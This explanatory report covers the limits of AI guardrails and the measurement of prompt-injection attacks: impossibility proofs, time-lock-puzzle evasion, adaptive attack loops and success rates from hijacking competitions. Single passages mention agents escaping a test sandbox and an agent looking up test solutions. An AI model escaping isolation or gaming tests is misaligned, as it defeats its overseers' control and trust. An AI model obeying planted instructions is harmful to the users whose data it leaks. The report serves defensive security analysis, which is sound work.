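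His informal argument about language is more convincing than the theorem for filters that have to judge what a person wants. He calls ambiguity the "Achilles' heel" of guardrails. For example, someone who asks how people break bank encryption could want a history of the subject, an academic discussion or instructions for a theft. He also lists attacks that use metaphor, pictures made of text characters or extreme politeness.

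A stronger version of this argument needs no theorem about programs. If a historian and a thief send identical messages, a filter that reads only the message must treat them alike, so it will either refuse the historian or help the thief. This version also covers usefulness, because refusing the historian counts as a failure. More rules about wording would not help, but checking the sender's identity and authorisation might.

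### Prompts of limited length

Real models have finite context windows, so in Theorem 3 Vassilev considers only the prompts that fit into one. In the first case, some forbidden prompts have no program of *n* bits or fewer that outputs them, and he repeats the argument with the search program. In the second case, every forbidden prompt has a program that short, so *T* is false for all of them. He counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because no checker will confirm a false statement. But a checker should not confirm false statements, so the second case reveals no weakness.

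The first case requires prompts whose complexity exceeds the length of the search program, which includes the checker. Vassilev puts the average token at four characters, so a window of a million tokens would hold about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits at eight bits per character. No prompt in that window can have a complexity much above 32 million bits, because a program can simply print the prompt. A classifier with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits, about 500 times as much. The argument therefore applies only to guardrails that are small compared with the prompts they check, which excludes this classifier unless someone could compress it enormously.

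The obstacle for real systems is therefore scale, not logic. Because there are finitely many prompts, a filter could in principle check each message against a complete list of forbidden ones, but nobody could write that list in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token messages, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Vassilev rightly says that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt. The number of possible prompts rules out exhaustive testing but does not show that an attack will succeed, because one rule can cover an enormous number of prompts, as the rule about lotteries does.

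Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, separates logic from scale more clearly. He studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run, under the rule that they must never perform a certain forbidden action. If programs can run for an unlimited time, the obstacle is logical, because no method can confirm every safe program as safe. A program that has behaved well for 1,000 steps may still break the rule at step 1,001.

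If programs must stop after a fixed time, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation until the time is up and see what it does. This is always correct but slow. No gatekeeper can be both much faster and always right, because someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. A time limit thus makes an impossible problem solvable, but only slowly, and a memory limit may not help much more. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, and in the worst case a checker needs roughly that many steps.

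### Filters that must be fast and useful

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) avoid two of the problems with Vassilev's argument. They require a prompt filter to accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source, which excludes a filter that blocks everything. They also require the filter to run significantly faster than the model it protects. They argue that an operator with the resources for a filter as powerful as the model could train a new model and do without the untrusted one.

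Their attack hides a forbidden request behind a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. The attacker chooses two large secret prime numbers, multiplies them to get *N*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solution is

$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod N$$

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Someone who doesn't know the two primes has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the previous result. The attacker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With primes 7 and 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, a solver needs ten squarings. The attacker divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and gets a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody is expected to find them from *N*.

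The attacker encrypts the forbidden request with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle, then disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as ordinary text. A language model that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose between possible next words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, so the resulting prompt looks innocent. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less time than the target model cannot solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

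This result is about evasion itself, but it is narrower than NIST's claim. Ball and colleagues prove that no fast filter can protect certain models, not that this is true of every model. They construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them, and acknowledge that such behaviour may be contrived. The proof also assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. They defend artificial examples by pointing out that a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that control digital money) seemed contrived too, until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

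Ball and colleagues also show that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with much more time cannot recognise the hostile prompts. Output filters can also fail when the harm in a reply is hard to detect. They conclude that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model. Their proofs cover filters without access to the model's weights and architecture, so they do not directly cover Anthropic's probes, which use numbers computed inside the model.

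*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves another limit, this one on software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. No such software can change similar prompts in similar ways, leave safe prompts unchanged, and also make every prompt safe. The proof gives each prompt a danger score and counts prompts below a threshold as safe. If the software leaves all of those prompts unchanged and changes similar prompts in similar ways, it must also leave some prompt exactly on the threshold unchanged.

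Without the condition about safe prompts, the software could avoid the problem by replacing every message with the same harmless question. The basic result guarantees only that one borderline prompt survives. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also survive, Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises. The theorem does not cover blocklists, output filters or better training of the model, so it does not apply to a bank that simply refuses suspicious messages.

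The same trade-off applies if Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper admits only programs that it can prove safe. It never admits a harmful program, but it rejects some safe ones. One example is a program that performs the forbidden action only if the gatekeeper certifies it as safe. A reliable gatekeeper never certifies this program, so it rejects the program even though the forbidden action never happens. Operating systems already use this approach with eBPF, which checks small add-on programs before they run in the system's core. An assistant limited to a few approved actions follows the same idea, and it also rejects some legitimate requests.

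Such failures may also be rare unless someone deliberately causes them. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Watching the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs in the longest group, but watching 128 steps missed none in any group. A program written to defeat a particular test can delay its unsafe behavior until the test ends. A low failure rate on ordinary traffic is therefore poor evidence of how well a guardrail will withstand a deliberate attack.

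### Constant testing, updates and limited damage

NIST recommends three practices based on Vassilev's proof. Red teams should keep looking for new hostile prompts, and developers should keep updating the guardrails against the ones they find. Vassilev treats an exploit as a matter of "when, not if", so organisations should also limit the damage from a successful attack and prepare to recover quickly.

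The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. If defenders quickly block every known attack, the attacker has to find one that nobody else knows about, called a zero-day exploit. Vassilev says this has often taken the resources of a country in conventional software. He adds that once hackers find such a flaw in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness. He considers language models harder to protect because their input is human language, which offers almost unlimited ways to hide a harmful request.

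For a thief who wants money, the aim can be written as a comparison. Let *F* be the cost of finding a new attack, *L* the most he can take from one victim per day, *d* the number of days before the flaw is fixed, and *k* the number of victims. The attack does not pay if

$$F>k\,L\,d$$

Suppose a new attack on a shop's refund assistant costs $5,000 to find, and the shop caps automatic refunds at $1,000 a day. If the shop fixes the flaw in two days, the thief gets at most $2,000 and loses money. If the fix takes a week, he can get $7,000. If three shops use the same assistant and each needs two days, he can get $6,000 in total. Red teaming raises *F* by removing the attacks that are easiest to find, quick updates reduce *d*, and limits on tools reduce *L*. A supplier that updates all its customers at once also stops the thief moving on to the next shop.

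The comparison is less useful when the attacker is not after money. A government that wants secret documents, or a group that wants help with a weapon, may spend far more than any value the operator would put on the damage. *F* can also fall without any change to the guardrails, since attackers can now use one LLM to search for prompts that defeat another.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that one successful red-team attack proves a system has a flaw, but no number of failed attacks proves that it has none. A better AI attacker will find more flaws in the same time, but its failure to find any still doesn't guarantee that there are none. The paper discusses the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape from an isolated test environment that OpenAI had tested and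 validated.

### How far the advice depends on the proof

NIST's advice does not depend on Theorem 2. Its March 2025 taxonomy recommended red teaming, monitoring and designs that assume some injections will succeed, more than a year before Vassilev's article appeared in the journal. NIST gave that advice mainly because attackers kept defeating the available defences. Even if the proof turned out to be wrong, a bank would be unwise to install a filter and never test it again.

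The proof also does not show that the advice works. An updated policy is still finite, so Theorem 2 still applies. Vassilev argues for updating on the separate ground that the proof gives attackers no method for writing a successful prompt. An attack on the old rules may fail against the new ones, but he says only that updating "may be effective". Experiments would be needed to show whether it makes attacks difficult enough.

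Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that impossibility results based on the limits of deduction, which they say include Chaitin's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of security. They don't indicate how large the remaining risk is. A filter that misses one hostile prompt in a billion and one that misses half of them both fall short of a guarantee, but a bank would use them very differently. It needs measured attack success rates to tell them apart.

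The three practices also have different drawbacks. Each update can block harmless messages, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did, so the operator has to retest usefulness as well as security. A cap on refunds doesn't need new lists of hostile phrases, and discoveries about language won't make it obsolete. The shop should set that cap first, then use red teaming to decide how much more to spend on filters. It can record how many hours its testers need to find each new attack. If that number doesn't rise after several rounds of updates, the updates aren't making attacks harder to find, and the shop should put more of its money into tighter limits and faster recovery.

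## Measuring how often attacks succeed

To judge whether its filters are worth their cost, the shop needs to know how often attacks get past them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, but it can vary widely between tests of the same model. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted hostile text in web pages and had the model Kimi K2 work through 1,024 tasks. The attack succeeded in 0.59% of the tasks with the original text, and in 95.41% when an automated attacker could revise the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts.

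### How testers build a test

Testing the building firm's email assistant would start with an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's email, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the firm's invoices sent to an outside address. The testers would then decide what the attacker controls and knows. He might control one email and know nothing else, or he might also know which model reads the email and which filter protects that model. The testers would also decide how many attempts he gets, whether he sees the results, and what counts as success.

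The scoring rule alone can change the measured success rate considerably. If the assistant writes a request to send the invoices but the email tool rejects it, one tester may count a success and another a failure. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of many models, an LLM judge counted 19.6% of the agents' runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Chen and colleagues reported a larger gap between two tests. In one, an LLM judge found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the planted text on at least 19.74% of pages. In the other, software checked whether the attacker had fully achieved his goal, and the original text succeeded in only 2.05% of tasks. The tests used different samples, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

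Automatic scores can also hide how an agent got its result. NIST reports that CAISI staff read the transcripts of agents attempting 40 hacking exercises and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online. Testers who measure attacks also need to read transcripts, because an attacker program that learns from a faulty scoring rule may learn to score well without hijacking the agent.

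### One attempt or a hundred

Most published rates describe a single attempt, but a stranger can send the building firm a hundred emails for almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

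Real attempts are not independent. Suppose an attack never works on half of the firm's requests and works 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but after a hundred attempts on each request, the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of them. The firm might also block him after the tenth email. But an attacker who sees why he failed can write a better email next time, in which case the formula underestimates the firm's risk.

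Chen and colleagues' results show errors in both directions. The researchers started mostly with text that a browser agent had encountered on real websites. After each failure, one LLM analyzed what had gone wrong and another rewrote the text. The attacker could change the planted text and its position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The third column below shows the result of applying the formula to the rate in the second.

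| Model | Original text, one attempt | Formula, 64 attempts | Measured, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

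The formula gives a third of the measured rate for Kimi K2 and more than double the measured rate for Sonnet 5. Attacks on Sonnet 5 probably succeeded immediately on a few tasks and failed on many others despite every revision. Sonnet 5 would have looked less secure than GPT-5.5 if judged by the original text alone, but it was much more resistant to an attacker who adapted.

### The hijacking experiment of January 2025

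*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published on 17 January 2025, describes tests by CAISI, NIST's testing centre, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute. The centre uses "agent hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. It tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces.

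AgentDojo has four environments: an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The staff spent several days fixing bugs in it and adding more serious goals for the attacker. The new goals were to run a program from an untrusted address, send out large amounts of a user's data, and send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

Together with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, they then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside, so a higher success rate could not come from wording that happened to suit the practice tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker may not need to know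 much about the workplace.

The staff also looked at five goals separately. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, and repeating each attack 25 times raised it to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked, so attacks on some combinations of task and goal must have failed almost every time. The repeated attacks all used the same text, and an attacker who rewrote it between attempts might have succeeded more often.

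The experiment is old, so its 81% figure is not a good estimate for an agent a company would buy in December 2026. Its lesson about method has held up better. The model did not change between the two measurements, so anyone who relied on the 11% figure would have misjudged the system they already had.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested whether 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had the same weakness. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

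The team's automated attacks all ran in a loop in which a program proposed candidate texts, scored the system's responses and used the scores to produce better candidates. The team allowed for white-box attackers and two kinds of black-box attacker, one who sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs and one who sees only its finished replies. They set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing it would take.

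Two of the defenses tested on AgentDojo, marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request, let through as little as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack.

Ma and colleagues' simulated attacker beat the detector PIGuard in 28.0% of cases. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, PIGuard did better than most detectors but still failed 71% of the time. Their attacker also had the detector's confidence score, which may explain part of the difference.

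MELON allows a cleaner comparison between attackers who know a defense's design and those who don't. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool requests again, since those must have come from the documents. An attacker who knew nothing about this succeeded 76% of the time. One who knew the design wrote text that did not trigger those requests during the second run, and succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret therefore gave MELON some protection, but not much.

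In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% of them. This compares one program with the combined efforts of a crowd, so it does not mean that a typical participant was better than the program.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally evaluated each one on the test its inventors had used. The percentages also measure how often a determined attacker with plenty of computing power succeeds, and the researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The results also don't apply to every kind of defence, because all 12 rely on a model to resist hostile text or on some check to recognise it. None sets a fixed limit on what the agent may do, like the shop's $100 cap, or separates planning from untrusted text, as CaMeL does.

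### What the large competitions counted

The security company Gray Swan has run two large public competitions in which people attacked agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, with almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later one, with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. CAISI staff were among the authors of that study. Chen and colleagues' automated test differs from both:

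| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | People | People | LLMs |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| Situations | 44 scenarios | 41 scenarios | 1,024 web tasks |
| Route | User's messages and planted text | Planted text | Planted text |
| Meaning of success | The agent breaks its policy | Usually, the agent acts harmfully and its reply hides this | The attacker achieves a goal set in advance |
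| What the rate counts | Successes per user session | Successes per attempt | Tasks broken within 64 attempts |

The last row matters as much as the others. Participants in the later competition could see the result of an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judgement. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use the 3.2% figure, which could miss successes that nobody submitted. The 2025 competition had more than 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, but the published average is 12.7%, presumably because one session can contain several attempts.

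In that earlier competition, planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct messages in 5.7%. For attacks aimed at forbidden actions, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. A bank that tests its assistant only by having staff type hostile messages may therefore be testing it against the kind of attack it resists best.

In the later competition, success rates for attacks using planted text ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between these rates and the earlier competition's 27.1% is not evidence of a decline, because the models were different, the later attackers usually had to hide what they had done, and the rates had different denominators.

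Comparisons between models within one competition are safer. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random false names so participants couldn't target a famous one, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. The gap between success rates of 0.5% and 8.5% is far too large to be due to chance. General ability explains little of the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on difficult science questions but had rates of 8.5% and 4.8%.

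The 0.5% attack success rate understates how vulnerable Claude Opus 4.5 is. It amounts to about 60 successes in roughly 12,000 attempts, spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. An attacker who wanted one particular result would have had about a one in three chance that a participant had already found a way to get it.

### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL, an open model. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once. The higher rates are the relevant ones for an attacker who reuses proven attacks.

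Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A supplier can therefore get an excellent score for a strong model by testing it with attacks collected from weak ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that the most widely effective attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. One group of nearly identical texts, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

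The 2025 competition produced a similar collection of 4,700 attacks. With a single query, these attacks made the tested models break policy in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten queries, they succeeded in close to 100% for most models. The success rate rose much faster than the formula would predict from the competition's average rate, again because the collection leaves out failed attacks.

### Weak spots behind a low average

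Several tests from the autumn of 2026 break down success rates by the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models that produced compliance documents. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average attack success rate, at 10.7%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and more than 80% for three small open models. Attempts to override Sonnet 5's instructions never worked and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time, but attempts to make it falsify content worked 45% of the time.

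Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on web pages. Their adaptive attacks got Sonnet 5 to give an answer the attacker wanted in 40.57% of cases, but to change something, such as a file or a message, in only 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. This is a problem for operators because permissions and spending limits don't prevent false answers.

An attack can also do damage without counting as a success. In the *INFUSE* test, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fairly low success rate of 8.4%, but the share of users' tasks the model completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the documents contained hostile text.

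*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that subtly alter the user's task instead of replacing it. Marking untrusted text lowered the attacks' success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1, but left it at about 17.5% for Kimi K2.5. Markers that separate documents from instructions may help little when the hostile text looks like ordinary document content.

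None of these results show how well the strongest models of late 2026 resist a persistent attacker. Chen and colleagues included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in their other tests but did not run the adaptive attack on them. They also found that a model's ability to spot an attack does not reliably indicate that it will resist one. In 74% of the cases where a model followed planted text, it had identified that text as an attack when asked separately.

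### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published hijacking results for several foreign models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow planted instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

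A ratio of 12 could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, and a buyer would treat those very differently. The ratio also depends on which American models were tested. CAISI used three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, the two families that later did well in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also American, had the worst rate there. The evaluation is good evidence that the DeepSeek models were weaker than those four, but a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it.

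TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the developers' services. That can be true only of models with public weights. The results for those models don't reflect any filters that a developer adds to its own chatbot, which makes them more relevant to a company that plans to host the model itself.

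Later results are more mixed. CAISI found GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards. This matters a great deal for misuse but less for hijacking, where the host is usually the victim and has no reason to weaken the model.

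The centre's other evaluations address different questions. Its summary on Kimi K2 Thinking covers ability, censorship and adoption but includes no hijacking rate. NIST reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. As of early December 2026, the centre does not appear to have repeated its January 2025 experiment on current American models and published the rates.

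### What an operator can learn from a low rate

Suppose a supplier tells the bank that 300 attacks on its assistant all failed. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time. A rate much above 1% is therefore unlikely, but only for attacks like the 300 in the test. If those came from an old public collection, the test gives the bank very little evidence of how often a fraudster would succeed with attacks he wrote himself.

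The bank must also consider how many attacks it will face. If 200 hostile payment references reach its assistant each month and 0.5% of them work, it can expect about one success a month. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because their participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. That is reasonable with respect to what attackers know, but the rates also average in every beginner's failed attempts. A skilled attacker with proven text could do much better, as the 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows.

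A low attack success rate is most useful for choosing between systems that faced the same attackers under the same rules. It is also a fair guide to how a system will handle people who paste in old attacks, who may be most of the attackers a small shop faces. It doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack would do, which depends on the shop's tools and limits.

NIST's advice on testing comes mainly from the January 2025 experiment. CAISI recommends continually improving shared benchmarks, designing attacks for the particular system, reporting results separately for each attacker's goal, and allowing repeated attempts. Separate results are useful because a rare success that exposes a whole customer database may matter more than a frequent one that sends a harmless email. NIST's report on the statistics of such tests, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model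 behind their analysis, according to NIST's list of CAISI's publications.

The bank could make a short list of the outcomes it fears most, such as a false fraud warning or a leaked balance. For each one, it would estimate how many attempts a fraudster could make before anyone noticed, and give its testers at least that many. The testers should know how the filters work and be free to rewrite their text after each failure.

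## Industry practice and the legal force of the guidance

Testers hired by the bank would probably not work from NIST's taxonomy alone. Security teams also use two catalogues from outside government, OWASP's Top 10 lists and MITRE's ATLAS, along with the safeguards that model developers publish. These cover many of the same attacks for different purposes. They would give different descriptions of the theft from the building firm, in which a stranger hid a paragraph in an email and the accounts manager's AI assistant sent him the firm's invoices.

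### Prompt injection as a risk, a technique, a product feature and a control

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its list of the worst security flaws in websites. It also ranks the risks of LLM applications, and prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers hostile text in both user messages and outside material, and treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. Its seven recommended measures include least privilege, human approval for risky actions and marking outside content as untrusted. In one of its examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using an LLM to polish his CV. NIST's taxonomy would leave this case out because nobody meant any harm.

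The ranking helps a programmer with limited time decide what to look at first, but it reflects contributors' judgement, so first place doesn't mean that prompt injection causes the largest losses. The theft of the invoices also fits more than one entry. SC Media, in a series written with OWASP, lists "excessive agency" among the other risks, and the firm's assistant had this problem because it could email anyone. Limiting whom it can email might protect the invoices better than any attempt to prevent prompt injection. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents, whose first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goal.

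MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' techniques, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue for ordinary intrusions. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in, collecting data or sending it out. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, with separate entries for the direct and indirect kinds. An analyst at the building firm could record the hidden paragraph under that number and the emailed invoices under a technique for sending data out, then check whether each step would appear in the firm's logs. NIST numbers the same injection NISTAML.015. The two schemes divide attacks differently, so a firm that uses both needs a table to convert between them.

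Developers build safeguards into their products. Anthropic told NIST in March 2026 that it defends against prompt injection by training the model, running classifiers on its inputs, outputs and internal activity, and asking users for permission. It also releases risky products in stages. It first offered its browser agent to about a thousand subscribers, because agents are unusually exposed to attacks on the open web. A firm that builds on a developer's model gets the training and classifiers without extra work, but it cannot inspect them, and the developer may change them without the firm noticing.

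SP 800-53 turns the problem into requirements that an assessor can check. Under AC-06 (least privilege), the firm could write down that the assistant may email only existing contacts. The assessor would then try to make the email tool send a message to someone else.

| Source | What it offers on prompt injection | How the firm could use it | What the firm still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | A ranked risk with examples and general remedies | Decide what to fix first | Proof that a remedy is in place |
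| MITRE ATLAS | A numbered technique within a sequence of steps | Plan tests and search logs | A decision on how much risk to accept |
| Developer's safeguards | Training, classifiers and permission requests | Stop many attempts with little effort | Limits suited to its own files and contacts |
| SP 800-53 | Controls with values to fill in | Assign duties and prepare for an audit | A choice of controls that suit an assistant |

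NIST's planned overlay would specify which controls to use. In the meantime, OWASP's advice can partly guide that choice, because several of its measures have counterparts in NIST's catalogue. Least privilege is AC-06, output filtering is SI-15, and adversarial testing is close to CA-08. The catalogue also provides what OWASP's short list lacks, such as named controls to audit and procedures for auditing them.

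None of these sources offers a complete fix for prompt injection. SC Media describes it as a weakness in how LLMs handle language, and OWASP does not expect anyone to patch it away. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the leading AI developers, calls it "a currently unsolved weakness" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). Britain's NCSC holds much the same view, so a supplier who promises to eliminate prompt injection contradicts both the industry's own body and the government's advisers.

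### How practice enters the guidance

NIST learns what companies do partly by asking them. On 8 January 2026, it published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* in the Federal Register. NIST asked about threats to agents, security practices, ways to assess security, limits on where agents operate, and wider needs such as research. Anyone could reply until 9 March. NIST planned to use the replies in voluntary guidelines and in its own tests of agents.

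A US agency that makes a binding regulation generally has to answer the significant comments it receives, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency doesn't. NIST has no comparable duty when it writes a voluntary guideline, so it can drop a good suggestion without explaining why.

Replying also takes time and expertise. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute review (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), counts over 80 substantive comments. Most of those it lists came from technology companies and their trade associations, with some from universities, think tanks and public bodies such as California's privacy regulator. A small building firm is unlikely to have sent one, although it may use products the guidance affects.

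### What the commenters agreed on

In NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that commenters widely agreed on three points: agents bring new threats, security concerns hold back their adoption, and established security principles still apply but need adapting.

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing documents to agents instead of building a separate set of rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi took this position. Extending the documents suits companies that have already organised their security around NIST's catalogue, and it avoids a second audit for everyone.

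The commenters' main worry was indirect prompt injection, and they did not accept a model's refusal as a security control. Two think tanks pointed to the success of adaptive attacks. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Such a layer would have stopped the building firm's email tool from writing to a stranger. Much of the industry is therefore closer to the NCSC, which puts fixed safeguards first, than to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which begins with training and filters. The Frontier Model Forum wants both fixed controls and defences that reason about what the agent is doing.

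Many commenters also recommended least privilege and isolation. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued for running agents in virtual machines rather than containers, a lighter form of isolation. Containers share the core of the host computer's operating system, so an agent that breaks into that core may reach everything else on the machine. Others wanted people to approve the most serious actions. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract with no human checkpoint.

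Several proposals were for things that no company could easily build alone. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed extending ATLAS and creating a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the CVE list for ordinary software. Researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, which means between one failure in a thousand tasks and one in a hundred thousand.

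### Where they disagreed

Okta, GoDaddy and many other commenters want each agent to have its own identity, though several of them are promoting their own designs. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) takes the same view. The foundation has maintained login standards for nearly two decades. If an accounts manager's AI assistant uses her login, the log cannot show which of them sent an invoice, and the firm cannot cut off the assistant without locking her out too. Giving the assistant its own identity would solve both problems, but it would not stop the assistant from obeying a hidden paragraph of instructions.

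Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST chose one company's design, every other company would have to build to it, which would give the chosen company a lasting advantage. They don't think one company could dominate the whole process at present, because the comments come from many parts of the industry.

Commenters also disagreed about how new the problem is. Many treated agents as fundamentally different from both chatbots and traditional software, but the Cybersecurity Coalition called agentic AI an evolution of AI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since even companies that see agents as new mostly want NIST to adapt its existing documents.

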